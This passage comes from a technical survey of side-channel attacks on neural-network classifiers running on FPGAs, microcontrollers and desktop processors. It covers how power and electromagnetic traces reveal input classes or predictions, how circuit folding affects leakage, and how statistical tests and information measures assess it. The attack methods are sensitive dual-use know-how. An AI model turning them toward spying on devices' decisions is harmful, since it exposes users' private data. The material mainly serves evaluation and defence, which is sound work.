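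These are high scores for single, unaveraged traces from a commercial accelerator, and the attacker did not need to know how the accelerator works. Liu and colleagues note that outcome recovery is sometimes more accurate than input recovery and suggest that the traces leak more about the output. The evidence for this is thin because the gaps in that direction are only 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Repeating an experiment can change the result by at least that much, since the input class attack on the three-layer network scored 80.0% in this experiment and 84.4% in another.

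The largest gap is in the opposite direction. The fully connected network misclassified almost half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so its predictions often differed from the true classes. The attack recovered the true class 54.7% of the time and the prediction only 41.0%, so that network's emissions revealed more about the picture than about the decision. This fits another of their results. When the attack network recovered the class of a digit, it relied mainly on the part of the trace from the first convolution, long before any decision.

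A control experiment helps to rule out the trivial explanation that the leak comes from a picture's pixels travelling across the chip before the network processes them. If it did, the attack should work equally well on a network with random weights. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on an untrained version of the three-layer network, and it failed. The leak therefore depends on what the trained network computes.

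Liu and colleagues' highest figure is also the hardest to explain. On a Raspberry Pi 3 running LeNet5, an early and fairly simple convolutional network, they recovered the true class of CIFAR-10 pictures 96.3% of the time. LeNet5 got only 72.4% right from the pictures themselves. An attack can in principle beat the network it targets, because the trace may contain details that the network fails to use, but a 24-point lead is remarkable for an attack network trained on about 9,000 noisy traces. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the flexibility of their attack network, but a flaw in the measurements could also explain it. For example, if an experimenter records the traces for all the pictures of one class together, slow changes in temperature can make that class identifiable. Sanjaya and Mishra guarded against a similar problem by randomising the order in which they recorded training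 and non-training images. Until someone repeats the Raspberry Pi experiment, the FPGA results are a better guide.

### How the circuit design changes the leak

Vitis AI's accelerator is a closed design, so Liu and colleagues could not change the circuit to see what made it leak. In a follow-up, *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) instead used FINN to compile one CIFAR-10 network (89.03% accuracy, 2-bit weights) into several different circuits for the ZCU104. They again recorded electromagnetic traces for 10,000 pictures and trained the same kind of attack network, this time to recover only the input class.

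With FINN's automatic settings, the attack was right 40.07% of the time on raw traces and 43.80% after alignment. That is about half its accuracy against ResNet18 on Vitis AI, although the networks differ as well as the tools. Both FINN results are close to the 42% that Meyers found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, also built with FINN for the same type of board. The agreement between the two laboratories may be partly coincidental, because Meyers measured voltage rather than electromagnetic emissions, averaged ten runs and targeted the outcome.

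The design choice that mattered most was folding. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons. Without folding, the chip has a separate circuit for each neuron and computes all 64 at once. With a folding factor of four, it has 16 circuits and uses each of them four times. Folding saves space on the chip but takes longer. Liu and colleagues compared three levels:

| Folding | Input class recovered | Pictures per second |
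|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

The least folded circuit, which does the most work in parallel, leaked the most. One would expect this if the class shows in the combined activity of all the units rather than in any single one.

Other differences between the circuits could explain part of the effect. The highly folded circuit emitted most strongly at a different capacitor, so Liu and colleagues had to move the antenna. That circuit's signal was also weaker and noisier. A better antenna or a larger attack network might recover some of the lost accuracy.

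Meyers's results also suggest that folding does not always help the defender. The 64-, 128- and 256-neuron networks had folding factors of one, two and four, so each ran 64 neurons at a time. Among the networks trained to leak, the largest was the easiest to read. Meyers attributes this to folding spreading the computation over more time steps, which gives the attacker 16 informative points in the trace instead of four. Among the ordinary networks, however, the 256-neuron network was the hardest to read. Folding may therefore weaken the signal at each moment while giving the attacker more moments to observe.

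The type of circuit made less difference. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of memory and two kinds of arithmetic unit. Three of the four combinations scored between 38.1% and 39.6%, too close to tell apart with 1,000 test traces. The fourth, which used the FPGA's general-purpose logic for both memory and arithmetic, scored 34.57%. The researchers suggest that this logic may consume less power and so emit a weaker signal, but they have not tested this.

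### Whether an attack carries over

A profiled attack is useful only if what the attacker learns on one device works on another. The experiments tested this to very different degrees:

| Experiment | Signal | Class recovered | Runs averaged per input | Access needed during the attack | Largest change between training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Power | Outcome, though the labels are ambiguous | 1 | Software with administrator rights | New traces, possibly of the same pictures |
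| Sanjaya and Mishra | Power | Outcome | 5 | Probe on the circuit board | New traces; a second board is not confirmed |
| Meyers | Power | Outcome | 10 | Sensor inside the same FPGA | New inputs, on boards already used for training |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Electromagnetic | Both | 1 | Antenna close to the chip | Equipment removed and set up again |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Electromagnetic | Input class | 1 | Antenna close to the chip | Different circuit for the same network |

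None of these experiments clearly shows an attack classifier working on a physical device that it was not trained on. Sanjaya and Mishra do not say whether they used two boards. Meyers used two, one of them in a climate chamber, but trained the attack classifier on traces from both. That design does not show how the classifier would perform on a third chip, but it does show that one classifier can work on two chips and across a range of temperatures. On the ordinary 256-neuron network, for instance, accuracy was 59% at 0 °C and 55% at 40 °C, close to the 56% at room temperature.

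The 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest to a realistic test. They trained an attack classifier, then set up the measuring equipment again and recorded new traces. The classifier's accuracy at identifying the input class fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. An attacker would face at least this much change in the setup, because an antenna is never in exactly the same position twice.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attack works when the circuit changes. They trained an attack classifier on each of their four combinations of memory and arithmetic unit, then tested it on the other three. Accuracy fell to around 10%, the same as guessing, even though the network, its weights and the type of board were identical. The best results, about 15%, were between two circuits with the same kind of arithmetic unit. An attacker who knows which network the victim uses therefore still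 needs the same compiled circuit, or one very much like it.

How hard profiling is depends on the product. Someone who wants to spy on a mass-produced camera can buy the same model, which probably contains the same circuit and weights, and feed it thousands of labelled pictures. Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who profiles a phone of a similar make and later hides an antenna near the victim's locked phone. They estimate that profiling took between 2 and 30 hours for each combination of network and dataset. With LeNet5 and handwritten digits, 5,000 traces were enough for 70% accuracy. To recover outcomes rather than input classes, the attacker must also see the profiled phone's predictions.

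Their experiments were easier than this scenario in some ways. They slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor to 600 MHz so that their oscilloscope could keep up, and used a signal from the board to mark the start of each run. The devices also ran only one classification at a time, while a phone runs many other tasks at once.

A hospital that trains its own model and compiles its own accelerator is harder to attack because the attacker cannot buy a copy. Sanjaya and Mishra describe a partial workaround in which an attacker without the victim's weights trains four substitute networks on similar data. However, they developed this method for membership inference, and they do not make clear whether the 62.2% figure comes from a network that was not used in profiling.

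An attacker who has several candidate circuits can at least find out which one the victim uses. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 traces of each of their four circuits to train a classifier that identified the circuit correctly every time. After identifying the circuit this way, the attacker could apply the attack classifier trained on it. A software update that recompiles the circuit would force the attacker to profile the device again.

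## Testing whether traces depend on the outcome

Traces may still leak information when an attack classifier fails, because the attacker may have chosen a poor method or recorded too few traces. Leakage detection is a simpler test of whether two groups of traces differ by more than chance would explain. It does not require an attack, so a manufacturer can use it to check a product before release.

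### The t-test

The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA, which engineers at the company Cryptography Research presented at a workshop in 2011. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, wanted laboratories to be able to check an encryption device without trying every known attack on it. The laboratory records one group of traces while the device encrypts the same data over and over, and another while it encrypts data that is effectively random. The null hypothesis is that the data has no effect on power, in which case both groups should have the same mean at every point of the trace. At each point the laboratory calculates Welch's t:

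t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here m is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far apart the two means would be by chance. Goodwill and colleagues treat a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. According to *Beyond TVLA*, a point that does not leak has about a 6.8 in a million chance of crossing that threshold.

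In their trials, an unprotected smart card failed within four minutes of measurement, with t reaching 74.9. A chip protected by masking passed after three hours, with no t above 3.94.

A detection does not mean that an attacker can recover anything. Suppose an evaluator records 5,000 traces of scans that a model labels "benign" and 5,000 of scans it labels "malignant". At one point the benign traces average 10.00 millivolts and the malignant ones 10.02, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then

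t = 0.02 / √(0.2²/5,000 + 0.2²/5,000) = 0.02 / 0.004 = 5

and the model fails the test. An attacker with a single reading from that point can do no better than guess "malignant" above 10.01 millivolts and "benign" below. This cut-off is only a twentieth of a standard deviation from either mean, so the guess is right about 52% of the time. With 20,000 traces per group, t would double to 10, but the attacker's guess would still be right only 52% of the time.

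The attacker can guess more accurately by averaging. If all of the spread were measurement noise, averaging about 1,100 runs of the same scan would make the guess correct 95% of the time. A single run would give the same accuracy if the attacker combined 1,100 independent points with the same small gap, which is why attack classifiers use long stretches of the trace.

### From fixed inputs to classes

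Some work on neural networks keeps the original design. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which proposes a protection for AI accelerators, compares one fixed input with uniformly random ones. This tests whether power depends on the input, but not whether it depends on the class, because random pixels look like static and belong to no class.

In their 2026 study of FINN circuits, Liu and colleagues adapted the test by comparing traces for CIFAR-10's aeroplane class (class 0) with traces for the other nine classes. They used electromagnetic traces from two networks with 1-bit weights, one with 1-bit activations and one with 2-bit activations. The network with 2-bit activations took longer to run, but they judged the leakage of the two to be similar. They recovered the input class from a third network, so the t-tests and the recovery rates describe different circuits.

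Comparing each class with the rest takes ten tests for ten classes, but it can miss a leak. If the classifier draws more power for aeroplanes than for cats but less than for ships, the differences may cancel out in the average of the other nine classes. Comparing every pair of classes avoids this but takes 45 tests.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, were early to compare classes in pairs, using hardware event counters rather than power. They ran image classifiers on an Intel Xeon processor and counted cache misses and branch instructions during each classification. They then tested all six pairs among four classes of handwritten digits and all six among four CIFAR-10 classes.

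Cache misses separated all 12 pairs at 95% confidence. The absolute t values ranged from 2.5 to 40.5, and ten of them also exceeded the stricter threshold of 4.5. Branch counts were much less informative. Three of the 12 pairs crossed the 95% threshold, compared with an average of 0.6 expected by chance, and the largest t value was 2.5.

### False alarms

Even a threshold of 4.5 produces false alarms if an evaluator applies it often enough. Sanjaya and Mishra, for example, kept 20,000 samples of each trace on their faster chip. If nothing leaks, testing that many points for one pair of classes gives an expected

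20,000 × 6.8 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.14

false alarms. Over the 45 pairs of ten classes, the expected number is about 6. An evaluator who reported a leak whenever any t passed 4.5 would therefore fail almost every device.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated how the problem grows with the length of the trace:

| Points tested | Chance of a false alarm at 4.5 | Threshold that limits the chance to 1% |
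|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.42 |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 4.89 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.73 |

Testing 45 pairs at 20,000 points each requires 900,000 tests, so the threshold should be about 5.7. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, gives nearly the same figure. Sanjaya and colleagues mention work that combines it with Welch's t-test. With a higher threshold, the evaluator will miss more real leaks. The leak in the medical example has a t of 5, which is below the new threshold, and the evaluator would need about 6,500 traces per group instead of 5,000 to expect a t of 5.7.

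Goodwill and colleagues instead require two independent sets of traces. A device fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction in both. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald give the probability of this happening by chance at one point as half the square of the single-test false positive rate. Over 900,000 tests, the probability is about 1 in 50,000. Requiring two sets again reduces sensitivity. If the evaluator splits the medical traces into two halves, the expected t in each half is only 3.5.

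Neither remedy helps if the groups differ in something other than class, such as room temperature, because the same difference may recur in the second set of traces. Goodwill and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving the two groups during recording.

Running the same few pictures many times causes a similar error. Suppose the 5,000 traces in each group of the medical example come from only 100 scans, run 50 times each, and that the average reading varies between scans with the same label by a standard deviation of 0.1 millivolts. The formula still gives t = 5, because it treats the traces as 5,000 independent scans. A calculation that allows for the repeats gives about 1.4, which is no evidence of a leak. To test for a difference between classes, the evaluator needs many different pictures from each class.

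### Separating the outcome from the input class

Liu and colleagues grouped their measurements by the class of the input, as did Alam and Mukhopadhyay. If the network is accurate, regrouping the measurements by its prediction would change little.

To isolate the outcome, the evaluator can hold the true class fixed, for example by comparing traces from pictures of 4s that the network labelled 4 with traces from pictures of 4s that it labelled 9. The evaluator can also hold the outcome fixed and vary the true class. If pictures of 4s and 9s that the network labelled 9 still produce different traces, the chip leaks something about the input that the decision does not explain.

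This test is difficult because good networks make few mistakes. The digit network that Moini and colleagues attacked misreads about 176 pictures in 10,000. There are 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label, so each combination has about two pictures on average. If the gap between the groups is a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the medical example, the evaluator needs more than 2,000 misread 4s to expect a t of 4.5, however many correctly read 4s there are.

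An inaccurate network is easier to test because it makes more errors. The one that Sanjaya and Mishra trained on CINIC10 mislabelled 81% of new pictures, so 10,000 new pictures of one class would give about 900 for each wrong label. But results from an inaccurate network may not apply to the accurate network that a company would sell.

Holding the class fixed is also not quite enough, because 4s that a network reads as 9s tend to look like 9s. They may have a closed loop at the top or more ink overall, and either could change the power consumption long before the network reaches a decision. The evaluator can pair each misread 4 with a correctly read one that has the same brightness and the same number of ink pixels, then test the differences within pairs. Another option is to fit a formula such as

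power = a + b × brightness + c × (1 if the label is 9, otherwise 0)

at each point and test whether c differs from zero. Both methods correct only for the properties that the evaluator thought to measure.

The position of a difference in the trace is another clue. Shukla and colleagues found that class differences in running time came from max-pooling, which happens well before the decision. A difference that first appears in the argmax loop is better evidence that the outcome leaks. The evaluator can also repeat the test on an untrained network, the control that Liu and colleagues used in 2025, to rule out differences that come from the pictures alone.

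An evaluator who has the model can go further by changing a picture of a 4 in tiny steps until the model's label flips to 9. The pictures just before and just after the flip are almost identical, so the early layers compute nearly the same values for both, and the traces should differ most at the argmax step. Repeating this with many different 4s gives two well-matched groups. However, the scores for 4 and 9 are nearly tied in all of these pictures, and leakage might be larger or smaller when the network classifies a picture with high confidence.

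### Differences that the mean does not show

Welch's t compares only means. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 traces for each of two labels and sorts the readings at one point into low, middle and high:

| Label | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Malignant | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The malignant readings are more spread out, but if the low and high readings lie equally far from the middle, the means are equal and the t-test detects no difference. Defences that randomise a computation can produce this kind of difference in spread.

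Pearson's chi-squared test would detect it. The test compares each observed count O with the count E that one would expect if the label made no difference, here 450, 1,100 and 450:

χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E ≈ 40.4

For a table of this size, a t of 4.5 corresponds to a threshold of about 23.8, so the result is a clear detection. Moos, Wegener and Moradi note in *DL-LA* that the test also works with more than two groups. An evaluator could therefore compare all ten classes at once, with one test per point instead of 45.

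The weakness of the chi-squared test is that its result depends on how the evaluator sorts the readings into bins. *Beyond TVLA*, by Mikulec, Breier and Hou, reports trials with between 5 and 50 bins on traces from a protected neural network. The number of bins that most often gave the strongest result varied from 10 to 50, depending on the inputs and how the bins were drawn. Trying several bin counts and reporting only the strongest result would produce more false alarms.

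Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson-Darling test, which needs no bins. The evaluator sorts the readings from both groups into one list, from lowest to highest, and goes down the list counting how many come from the first group. If the groups do not differ, the count should stay close to half. With n readings in each group, and M_i of the first i readings coming from the first group, the statistic is

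A² = sum over i of (2M_i − i)² / (i(2n − i))

The denominator is smallest near the two ends of the list, so the test gives extra weight to differences among unusually low or high readings. A threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate per point as a threshold of 4.5 does for t.

They tried it on a microcontroller that computed a single neuron of a digit classifier, performing its 784 multiplications in a new random order on each run. The two groups of 25,000 traces differed only in the value of one pixel. In the comparison they show in detail, t stayed below 4.5 throughout, while A² crossed its threshold at three points. In all four comparisons, A² stayed above its threshold from about 20,000 traces per group onward, while t generally remained close to 4.5.

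Three points are limited evidence, because each comparison covered 108,300 points and chance alone would produce about 0.74 crossings on average. Mikulec and colleagues therefore checked whether the test had found something an attacker could use, using the two strongest peaks from each method to attack one of the neuron's weights with a separate set of 50,000 traces. The Anderson-Darling peaks led to the correct exponent, the part of the number that sets its rough size, and the t-test peaks did not. This supports their case, but the weights they considered have only 14 possible exponents, so the result could have been luck. Because the experiment concerned a pixel and a weight, it also doesn't show how well the test would detect a leaked outcome.

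These tests all examine one point at a time, but deep-learning leakage assessment, which Moos and colleagues developed, uses the whole trace. The evaluator trains a neural network to tell two groups of traces apart, then counts how many new traces it sorts correctly. If the traces contain no information about their group, the network will be right half the time on average, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each score. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, detecting leakage takes 470 new traces if the network is 60% accurate and 45,600 if it is 51% accurate.

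In nine trials on an encryption algorithm with various defences, this method outperformed both the t-test and the chi-squared test. It can combine many points in a trace and works on badly aligned traces. It also produces one result for the whole trace, so longer traces do not cause more false alarms. But a poorly chosen network can miss a leak, and Moos and colleagues do not claim that the method is always better.

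The attacks on classifiers are in effect the same test with ten groups instead of two. Even against the most heavily folded FINN circuit, Liu and colleagues recovered the input class for 26.6% of about 1,000 test traces. That is about 266 correct answers, whereas guessing would give about 100, give or take 10 or so. Successful recovery on new inputs is therefore also evidence that traces depend on the outcome, and usually very strong evidence.

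Ding and colleagues combine weak evidence from many points without training a network. They use each point's p-value, which is the chance of a t at least as large as the measured one if nothing leaks. Among 20,000 points without a leak, about 200 should have a p-value below 0.01. If 400 do, something is probably leaking, even if no single t reaches 4.5. Their statistic, higher criticism, would be about 14 here, above the threshold of 10.1 for a 1% false-alarm rate. But the calculation treats the points as independent, and neighbouring points in a power trace often rise and fall together.

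### What a passed test shows

Alam and Mukhopadhyay conclude that if the test cannot distinguish the classes, an adversary cannot exploit the measurements. *No TPU Left Behind* claims only that a device that passes the test is secure against first-order attacks, which rely on differences in the mean at single points. Even this narrower claim holds only if the test was sensitive enough.

In the medical example, t would average 5 but would vary by about 1 from one experiment to the next. The test would therefore miss this real leak about three times in ten. Whitnall and Oswald give a formula for the total number of traces an evaluator needs:

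N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, z₁ is the threshold, and z₂ depends on the acceptable risk of missing a leak (1.645 for a 5% risk). The medical example has a d of 0.1, so with a threshold of 4.5 the evaluator needs about 15,100 traces in total. Whitnall and Oswald found that attackers could extract encryption keys using gaps with a d of about 0.04. Detecting gaps that small would take about 94,000 traces.

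A pass also applies only to the compiled circuit, inputs and measuring set-up that the evaluator tested. A loose cable or a badly placed probe can make a leaky device pass, so the evaluator should first confirm that the equipment can detect a known leak. In its international standard for testing encryption hardware, ISO/IEC (2024) rates the assurance from its tests as low to medium and warns that attackers with more resources may still succeed. The standard covers only operations that use keys, so it does not cover a classifier's decision.

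*Confident Leakage Assessment* proposes using confidence intervals so that an evaluator can support a claim that leakage is absent. Suppose an evaluator repeats the medical test with more traces, 100,000 per group, and measures a gap of 0.001 millivolts at some point. The standard error is about 0.0009, so an interval of 4.5 standard errors on each side extends to 0.005 millivolts. Even if the true gap were that large, an attacker with one reading from that point would guess the label correctly only 50.5% of the time. But the interval covers only one point. If a thousand independent points each had a true gap of 0.001 millivolts, an attacker who combined them would be right about 53% of the time. Yet the device would still have roughly a 70% chance of passing the t-test at all of them.

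## Measuring how much of the outcome leaks

A t-test can show that power consumption depends on a classifier's decision, but not how much an attacker learns from a trace. Researchers measure that amount in several ways, and *The Side-channel Metrics Cheat Sheet*, a survey of such measures, warns that they can conflict. The table gives six of them for one experiment, in which Sanjaya and Mishra recovered a microcontroller's predictions from its power traces. They report the first four figures, and the last two are calculated from these.

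| Measure | Question it answers | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the attacker's first choice right? | 62.2% | 11.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is it right for the average class? | 62.0% | 10% |
| Top-2 accuracy | How often is the right class among the first two choices? | 87.2% | about 20% |
| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a trace from a class score higher for that class than a trace from another class? | 0.955 | 0.5 |
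| Guessing entropy | How far down the attacker's list is the right class, on average? | 1.5 to 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty about the class does the trace remove? | at least 1.16 bits | 0 bits |

### Counting right answers

Accuracy is easy to understand but misleading without the majority baseline, the score from always naming the most common class. *The Curse of Class Imbalance and Conflicting Metrics with Machine Learning*, by Picek, Heuser and colleagues, gives an extreme example from encryption. They trained attack classifiers to read the Hamming weight of a byte from the power consumption of a protected smart card. The attack classifier reached 27.3% accuracy by answering "4" for every trace, because 70 of the 256 possible bytes have that weight. Without the baseline, 27.3% would look much better than chance, since there are nine possible weights.

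Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracies for each class. An attack that always names the same one of nine classes then scores 100% on that class, 0% on the other eight and 11% overall. The two measures can rank attacks differently. When Sanjaya and Mishra tried to recover which of eight bands the network's confidence fell in, logistic regression had an accuracy of 19.3%, slightly below the majority baseline of 19.4%. Its balanced accuracy was 28.3%, more than twice the 12.5% expected from guessing. Extra Trees had higher accuracy (27.5%) but lower balanced accuracy (24.9%).

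Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives a class with very few test traces as much weight as any other. If one of the eight bands had only ten test traces, two more lucky guesses there would raise balanced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

Neither figure shows which classes the attacker mixes up. For that one needs the confusion matrix, a table of true labels against guesses. Suppose a medical classifier has four equally common outcomes, and an attack on 400 scans gives these results:

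| Device's outcome | Guess: healthy | Guess: benign tumour | Guess: early cancer | Guess: late cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign tumour | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Early cancer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Late cancer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The accuracy is only 50%, but the attacker always knows whether the device found cancer.

### Ranking the classes

Most attack classifiers score every class, so they produce a ranked list rather than a single guess. Top-k accuracy is how often the right class is among the first k. It should also be compared with chance, because a random ranking of ten classes puts the right one in the top two 20% of the time, and with only two classes, top-2 accuracy is always 100%.

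The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen trace from a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen trace from another class. With more than two classes, researchers usually calculate AUC for each class against the rest and average the results. AUC tends to look impressive when there are many classes, because most of the comparisons are easy. The logistic regression attack on the microcontroller had an AUC of 0.929, although the highest-scoring class was correct only 52.2% of the time.

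AUC also averages over every cut-off, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be useful. Sanjaya and Mishra's membership attack on a digit classifier had an AUC of 0.62. When they limited false alarms to 1% of non-members, the attack identified only 1.4% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Guessing entropy is the average position of the right class in the attacker's ranked list. Sanjaya and Mishra don't report it, but their other figures put it between 1.5 and 2.4, since the right class came first 62.2% of the time, second 25.0% of the time, and between third and tenth the remaining 12.8%. Very different attacks can have the same guessing entropy. An attack that always ranks the right class second has a guessing entropy of 2, and so does one that ranks it first eight times out of nine and tenth the other time.

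The measure comes from attacks on encryption keys, where the attacker combines many traces before ranking the candidates. Accuracy on single traces can be a poor predictor of how well such attacks work. Picek and colleagues added artificial training traces for the rare Hamming weights. On one FPGA, their confusion matrices imply that accuracy fell from about 26% to about 19.5%, yet the attack generally needed fewer traces to find the key. The same could happen with a classifier that processes one input repeatedly, but an attacker with only one trace of each input can't combine traces this way.

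### Mutual information

All these measures depend on a particular attack. Mutual information depends only on the device, the measuring equipment and the inputs. Call the outcome Y and the trace X. The uncertainty about the outcome before the attacker sees a trace is its entropy,

H(Y) = −sum over classes of p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is how often the device returns class y. Entropy is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once the attacker has seen the trace, and the mutual information is the difference:

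I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If every trace narrowed ten equally likely classes to five, the remaining entropy would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the trace would leak exactly one bit. Mutual information is zero only if traces and outcomes are independent, and it reaches H(Y) only if the trace always determines the outcome.

No one can calculate the leakage exactly for a real device, because that would require the full probability distribution of the traces. But any attack's accuracy sets a lower bound on it, through an inequality that Robert Fano published in 1961. Suppose an attack on K classes is wrong a fraction e of the time.

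1. The attacker works out the guess from the trace, so the guess cannot contain more information than the trace. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the trace is therefore no greater than the uncertainty that remains after seeing only the guess.
2. Learning whether the guess is right would settle at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.
3. If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, there are K − 1 classes left, with an entropy of at most log₂(K − 1). This happens a fraction e of the time.

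Adding the two amounts gives H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), and therefore

I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

For an attack with 62% accuracy on ten equally common classes, this is 3.32 − 0.96 − 0.38 × 3.17 = 1.16 bits. The table applies the formula to some of the published accuracies, treating the classes as equally common:

| Attack | Accuracy | Classes | Minimum leakage | Maximum possible |
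|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, power | 62% | 10 | 1.16 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Desktop processor, energy counter | 93% | 10 | 2.73 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Desktop processor, energy counter | 68.8% | 50 | 3.0 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Desktop processor, energy counter | 50% | 100 | 2.33 bits | 6.64 bits |

The attack with 68.8% accuracy implies a larger minimum leak than the one with 93%, because identifying the right class out of 50 takes more information than identifying it out of ten. As a share of the maximum possible leak, however, its minimum is smaller, at 53% compared with 82%. The desktop figures are also uncertain because that experiment may have used the same photographs for training and testing.

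The microcontroller did not predict every class quite equally often, but this matters little. Its most common prediction made up 11.1% of the total, so the entropy of its predictions was at least 3.17 bits and the leak was at least about 1.0 bit.

### Why a weak attack proves nothing

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum, and often a low one. In the cancer example, the guess carries exactly one bit, since it always separates two outcomes from the other two. The formula gives just 0.21 bits because it uses only the 50% accuracy and assumes the worst case, in which a wrong guess gives the attacker no information about which of the other classes is right.

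Using more of the attacker's ranking than the top guess raises the minimum leak. In the microcontroller experiment, the attacker ranked the right class first with probability 0.622, second with probability 0.250 and lower with probability 0.128. The entropy of these three outcomes is 1.31 bits. If the right class ranked lower than second, it could be any of the other eight, which adds at most 0.128 × 3 = 0.38 bits of uncertainty. The trace must therefore leak at least 3.32 − 1.31 − 0.38 = 1.63 bits, compared with a minimum of 1.17 bits calculated from the 62.2% accuracy alone.

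The larger problem is that the attack may be poor. An attack on ten classes that is right 10% of the time gives a minimum leakage of zero, however much the device leaks. Sanjaya and Mishra's membership attack had an AUC of 0.873 using only the argmax part of the trace. When they added the last layer, the AUC fell to 0.805, and when they also added the activation function before that layer, it rose to 0.907. The longer trace contains at least as much information as the argmax part alone, so the fall to 0.805 reflects a weakness in the attack.

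Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, note that two points in a trace can each reveal nothing alone but leak a secret in combination. Suppose the power at one moment depends on a random bit, and the power at a later moment depends on whether that bit matches the diagnosis. An attack that examines each moment separately will do no better than chance, even though the two together reveal the diagnosis.

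Calculating a maximum for the leak requires the error rate of the Bayes predictor, which always chooses the most probable class given the trace. No attack can be more accurate. If the 62% attack were this good, the remaining uncertainty would be at least 2e bits, where e is the error rate, or 0.76 bits here. This second inequality holds for error rates up to one half, and Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) take it from Hellman and Raviv (1970) in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*. The leak would then be between 1.16 and 2.56 bits. The range is wide even with the best possible attack because accuracy depends only on the attacker's first choice.

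### Approximating the best attack

A better estimate uses the probabilities that the attack classifier assigns. Let m(y|x) be the probability it gave to the class that turned out to be right. The perceived information is

PI = H(Y) + average of log₂ m(y|x)

over new test traces. If an attack on ten equally common classes gave the right class probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 on three traces, the perceived information would be 3.32 − 1.88 = 1.44 bits. Apart from sampling error, it never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it only if the probabilities are exactly right. A few confident mistakes can make it negative. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* describes it as an estimate of the mutual information biased by the evaluator's model, so that the result may depend heavily on how good the evaluator is.

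Masure, Cassiers and colleagues, in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, add an upper limit called the training information. This is the perceived information calculated on the traces used to fit the model, where the model looks better than it is. On average, the best attack within the chosen family of models, such as neural networks of a certain size, lies between the perceived information and the training information. Doubling the number of profiling traces roughly halves the gap between them. If a manufacturer will tolerate 0.1 bits and the perceived information is above that, the device fails. If the training information is below 0.1 bits, no model in that family should be able to extract more. Masure and colleagues acknowledge that the training information is not guaranteed to exceed the mutual information, so an attacker with a different kind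 of model might still do better.

Gupta and colleagues instead try to get close to the Bayes predictor by automated search. They use AutoGluon, a program that tries many machine-learning methods, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify small tables of data. On artificial data with a known answer, the version that did best without noise was off by about 0.3% of the outcome's entropy. After they scrambled half the labels, its error rose to 21%, while another version's was 7%.

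The versions differ in how they calibrate the predictor, meaning how they adjust its probabilities to match real frequencies. Calibration matters because Gupta and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the predictor's own probabilities without checking them against the right answers. If a predictor is 99% sure of every guess between two equally common classes but right only half the time, their formula would give a leak of 0.92 bits when there may be none. The perceived information would be −2.3 bits, an obvious sign that the predictor is bad.

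Gupta and colleagues also tested the method on the response times of a web server, where half the cases contained a leak. It judged up to 99% of cases correctly when the leak caused a delay of more than 25 microseconds and the two classes were equally common. For shorter delays, the best result was about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments had two classes and at most 154 measurements per example, far fewer than the 20,000 samples in a microcontroller trace. They leave power consumption to future work.

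In *Leakage Certification Made Simple*, Chowdhury, Brunetta and colleagues (2024) proposed estimating the mutual information directly. They objected that perceived and training information give only loose limits, take long to estimate and are biased. Their estimator approaches the true value as the number of traces grows, but it works only with up to about 30 points per trace. For longer traces, an evaluator would first have to select or combine points, which can lose information but not add any, so even an exact value for 30 points is only a minimum for the whole trace.

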